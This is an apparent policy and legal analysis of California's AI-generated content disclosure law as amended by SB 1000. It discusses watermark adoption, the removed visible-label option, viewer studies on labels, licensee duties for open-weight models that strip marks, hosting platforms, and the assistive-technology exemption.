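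The Act does little about forgery. It puts no duty on the forger, and its "tamper with" requirement may not cover copying. Copying a mark leaves the original untouched, so Heron could argue that nobody has tampered with it. Becker clearly had forgery in mind, since he listed "spoofing attacks" among the weaknesses of current marks, but the final text doesn't use that term.

### How many generators mark their pictures

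Most image generators added no detectable mark before the law required one. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used systems, mostly from the top results of Google and Apple's App Store. They made at least two images with each, read the documentation and any public code, and checked the images for metadata, C2PA records and two kinds of watermark. They found marks in 19 systems, or 38%.

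| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Services using another company's model through an interface | 15 | 6 |
| Open models on the website Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Services using other models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

The total of 19 includes five systems that marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, five of them in C2PA's format, and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, and its metadata wasn't in C2PA's format, so the researchers found no system that combined a C2PA record with a watermark they could detect. They may have missed some watermarks, because they could check only for those with a public detector.

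Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. That count was too low, because Rijsbosch and colleagues had already detected a watermark in images from Stability AI's DreamStudio. Google had gone furthest by then, marking all of its AI-generated images, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on its watermark.

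Large companies have since added more marks. OpenAI now uses both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks. Indicator reported in August 2026 that some large providers did not publicly commit to watermarking until after the California and European rules took effect.

Many of the smaller services in the 2025 audit would have been below California's old million-user threshold, but SB 1000 now covers them if people in California can use them. Services that use another company's model can't assume that it will mark their images. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had built watermarking into some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't detect the watermark in many of the services that used the two companies' models.

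## The optional visible label that SB 1000 removed

A hidden mark doesn't help someone who sees Heron's burning ferry in a group chat and doesn't think to check it. For 59 days in 2026, the Act also required large providers to offer a label that people could notice without a tool. SB 1000 removed that requirement on September 30.

### What SB 942 required

The old wording, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces, required a provider to offer users the option of a manifest disclosure in images, video and audio. The choice belonged to the person making the picture, not to the people who would later see it. The label had to meet three conditions:

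- It identified the content as AI-generated.
- It was clear, conspicuous, appropriate for the medium and understandable to a reasonable person.
- It was permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as was technically feasible.

A caption on Heron's website would not have counted, because the label had to be in the content itself. The Act didn't specify whether the label should be on by default, so Heron could probably have complied by offering it as an unchecked box in its export menu.

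The rule worked poorly for edited pictures because it covered content that a system had only altered, but required the label to identify all content as AI-generated. A real photograph to which Brushwork had added a helicopter would have carried the same label as an entirely invented scene.

SB 1000 does not forbid visible labels. Heron may keep the option, drop it or label every picture. It may also use a label that is faint or easy to crop, because SB 1000 removed the three conditions along with the duty to offer the option. Separate laws still require visible notices in some settings. AB 2355 requires clear disclosures on AI-altered campaign materials, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

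### The arguments for removal and the evidence behind them

Senate staff reported "concerns" that visible labels would be "easy to spoof" and could confuse users, in analyses that CalMatters reproduces. Staff didn't name anyone who had raised the concerns or give an example, but labels are clearly easy to spoof. Anyone with a photo editor can type "AI-generated" across a genuine photograph of a police beating. SB 942 made the official label hard to remove but not hard to imitate. A signed record is much harder to forge because a forger would need the provider's private key. Forgers never needed Heron's label option, though, and can still use a photo editor. Removing the option helps only indirectly, if viewers who rarely see official labels are slower to believe a forged one.

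One of SB 1000's findings is that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, both in the record of where content came from and in the people or institutions the content shows. The bill offers no evidence for this. Such a conflict could arise if a phone signed a real photograph and someone then added a false AI label. Viewers would read "AI-generated" while a checking tool would report that the photograph came from a camera.

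Providers could also have caused conflicts between the visible label and the hidden mark. The label on the helicopter picture would have read "AI-generated", while the hidden mark must now show that the system altered the picture. The Legislature could have fixed that by rewriting the label. The May 2024 draft of SB 942 on LegiScan required the visible notice to be consistent with everything else in the communication, but that condition was later removed.

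Becker himself argued that visible labels create "a binary signal" that leads people to take unlabeled content as authentic and labeled content as suspect, whether or not either inference is right. He cited no research in his statement, although researchers had already tested both inferences.

TechNet called the label duty "unfeasible", but the passage that the Assembly's staff quoted from its letter gives no reason. It is easy to put words on a picture, but cropping can remove them unless they run across the middle like the watermark on a stock photo, and few users would choose that. However, the old duty required the label to be durable only as far as was technically feasible, so a label in the corner might have been enough.

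ForensicVB made the gravest claim, warning in its letter that an AI label, accurate or not, can delay investigations into child sexual abuse material. It also said "it has been reported" that offenders on the dark web label real abuse imagery as AI-generated, expecting investigators to turn to other files. The writer relied on professional experience, but the passage in the Senate analyses identifies no report, case or police force. The tactic is believable and the harm would be severe, but this is a weak argument against the optional label because offenders can type the label themselves. An investigator who knows of the tactic should distrust any visible label, whatever the Act requires of AI companies.

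Nobody discussed any of this when the Assembly committee heard the bill on June 16. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), records a presentation by Becker, brief support from a lobbyist for Google and Adobe, and no questions from members. The same afternoon, the committee voted for SB 1146, which called for a clear disclosure in health advertisements that show an AI-generated doctor, so its members evidently did not think visible labels were harmful in general.

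A TechNet witness raised a different objection that day, to a bill on synthetic performers in advertisements. He argued that if labels appear everywhere, consumers learn to ignore the ones that matter. That is a reasonable worry about compulsory labels, but an optional label was unlikely to become that common.

### CITED's reply

CITED wanted Becker to keep the option and called visible labels "the most accessible way a consumer can quickly discern the origins" of content. It accepted that labels could sometimes mislead the public, but thought their usefulness outweighed that risk in "the vast majority of use cases". It also noted that Washington State had just adopted a similar rule. The parts of CITED's letter that the Senate's staff quoted contain no data either.

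Its point about speed is hard to dispute, because a viewer can read a label at a glance but needs the right provider's tool to read a hidden mark. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users some of the hidden information. That will make it quicker to see, but not for pictures in emails, on small websites or in print.

An optional label doesn't stop someone who wants to pass off the ferry fire as news, because that person won't check the box. The option was more useful to honest people. Suppose a satirist posts the ferry picture as a joke, with a caption explaining it, and a stranger reposts the picture without the caption. A label inside the picture would have had a fair chance of staying in the reposted copy. The satirist can still add words in a photo editor, but Heron no longer has to offer a label that is hard to remove.

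### What labels do to viewers

The most detailed measurements come from Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts each, in random order. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, picked at random. The label read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

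| Images | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| AI images labeled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI images labeled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabeled images, among people who had seen labels | +0.019 |
| Unlabeled real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabeled AI images only | +0.011 (not statistically significant) |

The drop for the "AI-generated" label is 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42). The rise for unlabeled images is about a fifth as large, at 0.057 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.100).

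So participants made both of the inferences that worried Becker, but their belief in unlabeled pictures rose only slightly. The evidence for that rise is firmest for real photographs, where it is harmless because people were right to believe them. For unlabeled AI images, the experiment was too small to distinguish a slight rise from none. The participants were also young, averaging 31, and unusually skilled online, so older users may react differently.

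*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports on a larger project of two survey experiments, in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, but they also made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. Readers could therefore doubt an accurate report on a flood because its AI illustration was labeled. Labeling only some AI images also made the unlabeled content seem more authentic, as in the German experiment.

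In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 participants judge true and false news posts, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, as lawmakers hope. They also made participants more hesitant about true claims with labeled AI images and more ready to believe false claims with human-made images. Even perfect labeling would not prevent that last error, because an old photograph of a real ferry fire, reposted as today's news, would correctly carry no AI label.

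*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) reports less alarming results from two online experiments with political images. Labels changed what people thought about an image's origin, but not whether they thought it was true or intended to engage with it. Labeling had almost no net effect on how people judged unlabeled AI images, because seeing labels made later unlabeled images seem more authentic but also made people more skeptical in general.

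The same experiments are the best evidence for the spoofing argument. Labels reduced people's belief that a human had made a picture, whether or not AI had made it. A false label on a genuine photograph of a police beating would therefore probably persuade some viewers that the photograph was synthetic.

Becker's prediction that labels make content suspect regardless of its truth is well supported, although *It Works When It Works* found no such effect. His prediction about unlabeled content has weaker support, because the effect is small where researchers measured it in detail and close to zero in one project. CITED was right that labels quickly tell people where a picture came from. None of the four projects tested a visible label that contradicted a hidden record, and none studied investigators, so neither the Legislature's finding about conflicts nor ForensicVB's claim has experimental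 support.

### Whether the results apply to an optional label

In these experiments, the researchers rather than the people who made the images decided which images carried labels. The German experiment labeled a random half of the AI images, which is closer to a compulsory rule that many companies break than to SB 942's optional label. Viewers probably react to a label in much the same way whoever chose it, but under an optional rule the unlabeled images would include nearly all the deceptive ones.

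The figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If makers label a share *p* of all AI images, the average belief in AI images changes by −0.091*p* + 0.019(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is about 17%. Below that share, people would on average believe AI images slightly more than if there were no labels. With the smaller estimate for unlabeled AI images, 0.011, the break-even point is about 11%. Both break-even points are probably too high, since people who rarely see labels have less reason to infer anything from a missing one.

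An optional label might well have fallen short of even 11%. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. This gives an honest illustrator a reason to leave the label off.

Labels don't always carry such a penalty. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image, and varied whether the AI image had a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter barely changed. Demand was about 10 percentage points lower among readers who thought the image was AI-made, even when the image was real, and labels slightly reduced that gap. The researchers concluded that readers' beliefs about the image affected demand, but they didn't assign those beliefs at random.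 Readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

Becker's argument about unlabeled content is therefore stronger against the optional label he deleted than against a compulsory one, which would cover many more pictures. The Legislature gave up little protection against deliberate deception, but it took a convenience away from honest creators. It could have kept the option with better wording, such as separate labels for "AI-generated" and "AI-edited".

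The same argument applies to the hidden marks that Becker kept. Once platforms show users what those marks contain, pictures from generators that ignore the law will appear without a notice beside pictures that have one. WITNESS (2026), the human rights group, supported SB 1000 but warned Becker in an August letter that such a mixture would teach the public that markings are "not a reliable signal at all". It was arguing for strict rules on licensees who strip out the marks, not for visible labels. Wider coverage is the remedy for both hidden marks and visible labels, and extending the hidden mark to small providers should increase coverage more than the optional visible label would have.

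## An open-weight model altered by a licensee

Heron, the imaginary company behind the ferry picture, also lets anyone who accepts its license download, run and change its image model. Tidewater, an imaginary maker of a poster-design app, downloads the model and trains it further on old travel posters. It also removes the marking step because that step slows the app down, so the app's posters carry no mark.

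Tidewater has the whole model on its own computers, so Heron can withdraw permission to use that copy but can't switch it off. If Tidewater had used the model over the internet, Heron's servers would have marked each poster, and Heron could have ended Tidewater's access by closing its account.

### Seven days from discovery to a missed deadline

A designer tells Heron that Tidewater's posters are unmarked. Heron's staff make a few posters in the app, look at its published code, and confirm at 9:00 on Monday, November 16, 2026, that Tidewater removed the marking step. Heron now has 72 hours to end Tidewater's authorization or send it a notice. If Heron sends a notice at the end of the 72 hours, the timetable is as follows.

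| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, November 16, 9:00 | Heron learns what Tidewater did |
| Thursday, November 19, 9:00 | Heron's 72 hours end, and Tidewater receives the notice |
| Monday, November 23, 9:00 | Tidewater's 96 hours end; by now it must have restored the marks or stopped using and offering the model, and told Heron which it did |
| Afterward, with no deadline | If Tidewater has sent no report, or has admitted doing neither, Heron must report it to the attorney general |

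The two periods add up to exactly seven days only if Tidewater receives the notice the moment Heron sends it. Tidewater's 96 hours start on "receipt", which the Act doesn't define, so the two companies could disagree about whether an unopened email counts. The hours also run through weekends, so a notice received on Thursday morning gives Tidewater two working days instead of the four it would have if the notice came on Monday morning.

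Strictly speaking, the 96-hour limit may apply only to Tidewater's report, not the repair. But Tidewater must state in the report which action it "took", so it has to act before it reports. If it can't restore the marks within 96 hours, it can take the app offline until it has restored them.

The notice must tell Tidewater that it is out of compliance and that Heron will have to report it to the attorney general if it doesn't respond as required. The Act doesn't require the notice to mention the 96-hour deadline, but Heron should include it, since a small company may never have read the Act.

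Tidewater could also falsely report that it has restored the marks. Heron doesn't have to check, and a false report doesn't trigger the duty to tell the attorney general. If Heron later learns the truth, its own 72-hour period probably starts again.

The attorney general must set up a way to receive these reports. The text that CalMatters reproduces doesn't say by when, what a report must contain, or what the attorney general must do with one. Until there is an official channel, Heron's safest course is to send a dated letter. The Assembly's last analysis of the bill predicted only "potential minor costs" for the Department of Justice, but that estimate came from an analysis of the June draft, which had no reporting channel.

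### What Heron must know, and about whom

Heron's duty begins only when Heron "knows" that an "identifiable" licensee altered the system so that it no longer complies. An unmarked poster doesn't prove that, because someone may have taken a screenshot of a marked poster, or Tidewater may have switched to another company's model. Heron knew by Monday because its staff tested the app and read the code.

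The Act didn't require them to do either. It states that a provider need not "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do with a system. A company that never looks into complaints therefore has fewer duties than one that does. A court might treat deliberately ignoring strong evidence as knowledge, but Heron could answer that the Act expressly excuses it from investigating.

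"Identifiable" has no definition. Tidewater clearly qualifies, because it has a name and an address. Someone who uploads a stripped copy of the model as "tramfan77" is a harder case. Heron may be able to message that account without knowing who owns it, and a court would have to decide whether a reachable username is enough.

The wording also leaves a gap when one party modifies the model and another uses it. Suppose tramfan77 removes the marking step, and Tidewater downloads that copy and uses it unchanged. Even if Heron knew all of this, it could have no duty to act against either of them, because tramfan77 may not be identifiable and Tidewater, though identifiable, didn't modify the model.

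*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, the blog post for software engineers, went further and argued that someone who publishes a model under a permissive license, one with few conditions, has no licensees "in the relevant sense". That seems wrong for a company like Tidewater, because it uses the model under a license and nothing in the Act limits "licensee" to people who negotiated or paid for a license. The post is more persuasive on the practical point that the developer will seldom have to act, since most people who download a free model are unknown to its developer.

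### A licensee that Heron simply terminates

Heron may prefer to end Tidewater's license, because termination doesn't require it to wait for a report or write to the attorney general. But the Act requires only a licensee that "receives a notice" to fix the system or stop using it. If Heron terminates the license without sending a notice, this part of the Act doesn't require Tidewater to do anything.

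SB 942 required a licensee to stop using the system after the provider revoked its license, and let government lawyers ask a court to enforce that. The June 2026 draft of SB 1000 also required the licensee to stop making copies and altered versions available. The August amendments tied the duty to the new notice instead of to revocation, and deleted the clause on court orders. They probably left out terminated licensees by accident, since it is hard to see why the Legislature would want revocation, the more severe step, to impose a weaker duty than the notice does.

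Other laws may still stop Tidewater. Heron could sue it for breaking the license or for infringing copyright, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters. Only Heron could bring such a case, and it might not want to pay for one. Tidewater may also be a covered provider, in which case it must mark its posters whatever Heron does.

Heron can avoid the problem by both terminating the license and giving notice. A termination letter that also contains the two required statements would arguably count as a notice, and Tidewater would then have 96 hours to comply. The Act lets a provider take "either" step, and nothing suggests that taking both would violate it.

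### From revocation to notice

The rule changed several times. This table compares the main versions, using the drafts collected by CalMatters.

| Version | What the license had to contain | What the provider had to do about an altered system | What the licensee had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942, 2024 | A duty to keep the system able to mark content | Revoke the license within 96 hours | Stop using the system after revocation |
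| SB 1000, February 9, 2026 | A duty to ensure that the system includes provenance data, where feasible | Revoke within 48 hours | The same |
| June 9 | A duty to keep the system in compliance, where feasible, and a right for the provider to revoke, suspend or terminate | Terminate within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable | Stop using the system or making it available, including copies and altered versions |
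| August 21, the final text | Nothing; the provider must tell the licensee about its obligations when it grants the license | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours | After a notice, fix the system or stop, and report within 96 hours |

The first draft of SB 1000 halved the provider's time but kept the same remedy. In June, Becker restored some of the time, limited the duty to identifiable licensees and added the sentence saying that providers don't have to monitor them. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the new language was meant to fit common licensing practices.

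TechNet still objected that the June draft "places the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers", and asked for rules that bound licensees directly. "Policing" was too strong, because that draft already excused developers from monitoring anyone, but it did make the developer carry out the penalty. Heron would have had to cut off its customer, Tidewater, within three days, and Tidewater would have had no duty under this part of the bill until Heron did so.

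The final text gives TechNet much of what it wanted. State law now requires Tidewater to act, and the attorney general takes over if it doesn't. Heron still has to deliver the notice, wait for an answer and report a failure. This is a real but modest administrative burden, and a licensor like Heron is often the only party that knows who its licensees are.

In a letter of August 17, WITNESS asked the Legislature to keep license termination mandatory, calling it "the only tool available" against a licensee that drops the marks. Four days later the amendments made it optional. WITNESS had also proposed a license term requiring a system that crops or resizes a marked picture to write a new record linked to the old one. The amendments deleted the paragraph where WITNESS wanted to add this term.

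WITNESS was right that AB 853's rules for platforms wouldn't apply to Tidewater, since they cover what a large platform does to a file, not what a licensee does to a model. But terminating the license would have done little to stop someone who already had a copy of the model. A notice that creates a legal duty is probably more useful, if the attorney general acts on some of the reports.

### Why revocation fits poorly with open licenses

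Many developers release software under standard open-source licenses, which let anyone use, change and share it. In June 2026 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to SB 1000. They argued mainly that these licenses are "perpetual and irrevocable". People build products on shared code because nobody can later take away their right to use it. A law requiring Heron to revoke such a license would make it do something the license doesn't allow.

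The coalition added that revocation was unnecessary because the Act already covered developers who alter and deploy AI systems. It proposed following the European Union's code of practice, which it read as letting open-source developers simply describe good practice in their documentation.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, an organization that promotes free software. He had three main arguments:

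- The AI systems in wide public use aren't open source anyway, and GitHub hadn't named one whose release the Act would prevent.
- The MIT and BSD licenses, two common permissive licenses, let someone who redistributes software add terms of their own. A developer could add one about marking.
- The GPL, a license that requires people who share altered versions to share them on the same terms, already ends automatically when someone breaks it.

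The first argument works for chatbots that run on a company's servers, but less well for image models that people download. Such a model may not be open source in the strict sense, for instance because its developer keeps the training data secret. But the developer can still license the parameters irrevocably, which would create the same conflict over revocation.

Kühn's argument about added terms is correct for new releases. But if Heron published its model in 2025 under an unmodified MIT license, it can't add a condition for people who already have the model. A new condition would also make the license less simple, and people choose standard licenses for their simplicity.

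The GPL ends when someone violates its terms, and removing a watermark doesn't obviously violate them. Kühn relied on another clause, which requires people who can't obey both the license and an outside legal duty to stop distributing the software altogether. He concluded that everyone from the original company down to its licensees would have to stop. A company could therefore obey both the license and the Act, but only by withdrawing the model.

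Tidewater may also have passed its altered model to 40 other people before Heron found out. The blog post pointed out that open licenses exist to prevent one company's decision from affecting everyone along such a chain of copies, and that the June draft assumed it could.

The August amendments remove most of the conflict. Heron can choose the notice without changing its license terms. Tidewater's duty to stop then comes from the Act, and an irrevocable license from Heron doesn't excuse it from obeying state law. Heron must still tell licensees about their obligations "when it provides the license", but it can probably do this with a paragraph in the license file or on the download page. That is close to what the coalition had proposed.

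The Act places duties on licensees as such only after they receive a notice about an altered system. However, a licensee that alters an open-weight model and offers it to the public may have to mark the model's output itself.

### When the licensee is also a provider

Tidewater trained the model further, changed its code and opened its app to the public, so it is probably a covered provider, like the hobbyist with the tram photographs. The coalition therefore had good reason to say that the Act already covered licensees like Tidewater.

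If so, Tidewater has been breaking the Act since its first unmarked poster. The 96 hours give it time to answer Heron's notice, but nothing in the Act excuses the posters it made before then. Government lawyers might choose not to sue over a prompt repair, but a company that restores the marks on day three could still face a penalty for the previous month.

The separate rule for licensees matters most when the altered system isn't public. Suppose an advertising agency alters Heron's model so that it no longer marks its pictures, and uses it only in its own studio. The agency isn't a covered provider, however many people see its advertisements. It can go on making unmarked pictures until it receives a notice from Heron, after which it must restore the marks or stop.

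A licensee who only deletes a single line of code is the borderline case. They have coded something, but it would be hard to call the result a new system. If they put that version on a public website, they could therefore dispute being a covered provider, but they would still have to obey a notice as a licensee.

### Marks that anyone can delete

Tidewater's change was easy because Heron's model made the picture and a small, separate program then added the watermark and the record. A developer can instead train the model to make pictures that are already watermarked. This is harder to undo because there is no separate step to delete, but according to the blog post, users can also train a watermark away.

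Signed records are even less suited to downloadable models. Heron can't include its private key in a public download, because anyone could use it to sign any picture in Heron's name. Each user would need their own key and certificate, or the software would have to send every picture to Heron for signing, which would defeat much of the purpose of running a model at home.

The Act requires a mark to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. According to the blog post, there are only two ways to apply this to open-weight models. Either the feasibility exception cancels the marking duty for them entirely, or it doesn't and publishing them in California is illegal.

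A reading between these extremes is more plausible. A provider must do what is feasible, and Heron can feasibly release its model with marking switched on and a watermark that survives ordinary handling of the pictures. If Tidewater then removes the marking, the system that makes unmarked posters is arguably Tidewater's and no longer Heron's. The separate rule for altered systems supports this reading, because that rule would make little sense if releasing an alterable model were already illegal. It is unclear how much a developer must do to make the marking hard to remove from the model itself.

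### Sites that offer models for download

From January 1, 2027, AB 853 also restricts the sites where people find such models. A "GenAI system hosting platform" may not knowingly make available a system that "does not place disclosures" under the Act's marking section. Wicks's earlier, unsuccessful AB 3211 would have banned websites from hosting AI systems that lacked a watermarking feature. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warned that this could seriously hamper open-weight models, and used Hugging Face as its example. AB 853's rule is considerably milder because it applies only when a platform acts knowingly.

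The definition of a hosting platform is missing an "of", which makes it hard to read. It covers sites that offer an AI system's code or parameters for download "by a resident of the state". The phrase could mean that a Californian downloads the model or that a Californian made it. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, took the first reading, which makes more sense because it covers foreign models that Californians can download. SB 1000 repeated the sentence without fixing it.

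Hugging Face, GitHub, and a university's download page all fit that reading, since the definition has no minimum size. As noted in the blog post, SB 1000 also increased the number of models a site must consider by including those from hobbyists.

Suppose Tidewater uploads its altered model to Hugging Face with the description "watermark removed". In January a user reports the page, and a Hugging Face employee reads it. The company now knows the watermark was removed, and must take the model down or get Tidewater to restore the marking. It has no 72-hour period to do so, and the Act gives hosting sites no notice procedure. If nobody at Hugging Face had read the description, the company would have a good argument that it didn't know.

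Many cases will be less clear. In the 2025 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, only two of ten open models on Hugging Face marked their images. A site's operators can't necessarily tell from the audit which of their other models comply. They can't always tell from the download either, because a file of parameters attaches no records by itself and may depend on marking software that someone else supplies. Text models place no marks, but hosting them shouldn't break the rule because the Act requires none for text.

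GitHub's June post on the coalition's position on licenses didn't mention this duty, although the duty is likely to affect sites run by two of the coalition's four members. The post did endorse using a model's documentation to tell users about good practice. From January, such guidance won't be enough for a site operator who knows that a particular model leaves its pictures unmarked.

The blog post predicted that sites would respond with automatic filters, block Californians, or require uploaders to declare that their models comply, and it criticized all three. A declaration seems the least harmful. It takes an honest uploader a few minutes and gives the site a reason to believe a model complies until someone shows otherwise. A declaration would be harder for a hobbyist who doesn't know whether a model built from three others still adds a watermark.

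The hosting rule could also help Heron deal with people it can't identify. Heron has no duty to pursue tramfan77, but it can send Hugging Face a link to the stripped model and evidence that the model doesn't mark its pictures. From January, the site would then have to act even if nobody knows who tramfan77 is. Copies that people have already downloaded would keep working.

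## A synthetic voice for a person who cannot speak

Tidewater removed Heron's marks to make an app faster. Ruth, an imaginary retired teacher in Fresno, has a better reason to want audio without them. She has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles, and can no longer speak. She types with her eyes, and software reads her words aloud in an AI copy of her old voice.

Until January 1, 2029, the Act doesn't apply to an AI system "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". Whether this exemption covers Ruth's voice depends on whose software produces it.

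One option is Apple's Personal Voice, an iPhone accessibility setting. The user reads a set of phrases aloud while they still can, and the phone builds a voice that resembles theirs. Later they type what they want to say, and the phone speaks it. ElevenLabs, by contrast, sells voice cloning to the general public, including people who narrate videos and audiobooks. Its software can work from old recordings, which helps people who have already lost their speech.

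Both products use a model trained on many people's recordings. The model imitates one person's pitch, accent and rhythm as it turns the words the user has chosen into speech.

### Disability Rights California's objections

In a letter of June 9, 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, Disability Rights California wrote that AI voice tools "function as a substitute for natural speech" for people with ALS, cerebral palsy and similar conditions. The group said that marking this speech risks "mischaracterizing human-authored speech as synthetic content" and may also reveal that the speaker has a disability.

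A mark on Ruth's voice message would correctly show that an AI system produced the sound, but it would mislead listeners who took it to mean that AI had written the message or that someone was impersonating her. The Act's marking duty doesn't cover text, so nobody has to mark a paragraph she emails to her sister, but the duty applies if she sends the same paragraph as a voice message, unless the system is exempt.

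The privacy concern depends more on the product. The mark must name the provider and the system, so if Ruth's provider makes only speech aids, the mark reveals her disability. A mark from a general service reveals little, because many people without disabilities also use synthetic voices.

These problems were probably less pressing under SB 942, because few makers of speech aids would have had a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so without an exemption it would have covered even the smallest makers.

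### From a download block to a delay

Becker tried several answers, which the drafts collected by CalMatters show.

| Version of SB 1000 | Treatment of accessibility products |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Exempt if the maker mainly markets and intends them for accessibility and designs them to stop people from downloading or storing the content, as far as technically feasible |
| March 26 | No exemption |
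| June 9 | No exemption, but every provider's hidden mark must show whether the system is mainly assistive |
| August 21, the final text | Exempt until January 1, 2029; the June marker starts on that date |

February's exemption would have suited live conversation. Ruth could have ordered coffee in her own voice, but her app would have had to stop her from saving a birthday message for a grandchild. This condition had some logic, since a voice that nobody can save is less useful to a scammer than an audio file. But it was easy to get around, because anyone can hold a phone near the speaker and record.

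Senate staff didn't explain in their April analysis why Becker had dropped the exemption. For more than two months the bill then had no special rule for people like Ruth.

Becker reasonably feared that people would abuse the audio exemption Disability Rights California wanted. Suppose a speech app lets users build a voice from any recording. A scammer could upload clips of a man speaking and use the copied voice to ask his grandmother for money. Even if the app's maker honestly designed it for people who can't speak, an exemption would leave the scammer's audio unmarked.

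Becker's June marker partly solved the authorship problem. Someone who checked Ruth's message would learn that it came from a speech aid, and could infer that the words were hers. But the marker worsened the privacy problem by adding a fact to the file that points directly to disability. Disability Rights California's letter has the same date as the June amendments, so it was probably about the March version, which had no marker.

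The committee's staff had suggested delaying only the marker, but the August amendments postponed the whole Act for assistive systems. Becker therefore accepted a full exemption lasting 27 months. The exemption is broader than the one Disability Rights California had requested because it isn't limited to audio. In return, the bill gained a ban on falsely claiming that a system is mainly assistive.

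That ban applies only to covered providers. It may deter a company from relabeling an ordinary voice cloner as a speech aid, but it doesn't apply to the scammer who uploads the grandson's voice to a genuine speech aid, or to someone who lies to the app about having ALS.

### Which systems qualify

SB 1000 takes its definition of assistive technology from a state welfare law. Off-the-shelf or customized equipment that supports a disabled person's abilities can qualify, and so can services that directly help the person choose, obtain or use it.

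This is broad enough to include an ordinary tablet that a therapist has set up for Ruth. The exemption is narrower because it requires the AI system to be designed to work primarily as assistive technology. The Act sets no test for "primarily", such as a minimum share of disabled users. The wording suggests that the maker's purpose matters most, so a speech aid shouldn't lose its exemption if students start using it to read textbooks aloud.

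A dedicated speech device is the easiest case. If a company builds a tablet with eye tracking and its own AI voice for people who can't speak, the system qualifies. Personal Voice probably does too, if a court treats it as a separate system from the iPhone's other AI features.

The answer changes if the device gets its voice over the internet from a company that serves many kinds of customers. The device maker may be exempt, but the system that generates the audio also serves advertisers and audiobook publishers. If the public can access that system, its provider still has to mark Ruth's messages. She might own a device that clearly qualifies for the exemption and never learn that her messages are marked. The voice company could offer a separate version for speech devices, though it is unclear how different that version would have to be.

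If Ruth uses a general voice-cloning service directly, the exemption almost certainly doesn't apply. She depends on the service as much as another patient depends on a dedicated device, but her need doesn't change what the company designed. Her messages must already carry marks, and from 2029 those marks must also indicate that the system is not mainly assistive, which could make a skeptical listener more suspicious of her.

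The Legislature could have exempted particular uses instead of particular systems. The service would then have needed to know which customers have disabilities, perhaps by asking for a doctor's letter. Ruth would have had to disclose her condition to a company to avoid disclosing it to strangers. An exemption based on design avoids this, but it leaves out people with disabilities who use general products.

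An app that describes pictures also qualifies for the exemption if its maker built it for blind people. It may gain little if it produces only text for the phone's screen reader to read aloud, because it then has nothing to mark, and the exemption mainly removes any duty to offer a checking tool. If the app generates its own spoken descriptions, the exemption also spares it from marking that audio until 2029. A general chatbot that can describe a photograph doesn't qualify, even if thousands of blind people use it for that.

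There is little reason to mark a description that one person hears through an earpiece. At the June 16 hearing, a TechNet witness made a similar point about a different bill, on synthetic performers in advertisements. According to CalMatters' transcript, he asked for exemptions for AI captions, audio description and sign-language overlays because they pose no risk of deception. That reasoning is weaker for Ruth's voice, because the software that lets her speak could also let someone else impersonate her.

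### The $50,000 penalty and its expiry date

A provider that falsely represents a system as mainly assistive owes $50,000 per violation, ten times the Act's general penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that advertised an ordinary voice changer as a speech aid for 30 days and left its audio unmarked could owe $1.5 million for the claim and another $150,000 for the missing marks.

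A provider doesn't have to claim the exemption to receive it. A company with a borderline product can leave its audio unmarked and make no public statement. If a court later decides that the product never qualified, the company owes $5,000 a day instead of the $55,000 it could owe if it had claimed the exemption. The Act doesn't specify whether "falsely" claiming the exemption includes honest mistakes, so a cautious lawyer would advise such a company to say nothing. That makes it harder for users and officials to tell which systems rely on the exemption.

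The rules change on January 1, 2029, and they don't fit together well afterward.

| Rule | Before January 1, 2029 | From January 1, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly assistive systems | Outside the Act | Must mark their content like any other |
| Marker showing whether a system is mainly assistive | Not required | Required in every provider's marks |
| Ban on falsely claiming that a system is mainly assistive | In force | In force |
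| $50,000 penalty for breaking the ban | In force | Repealed |
| General $5,000 penalty for breaking the ban | Doesn't apply | Still doesn't apply |

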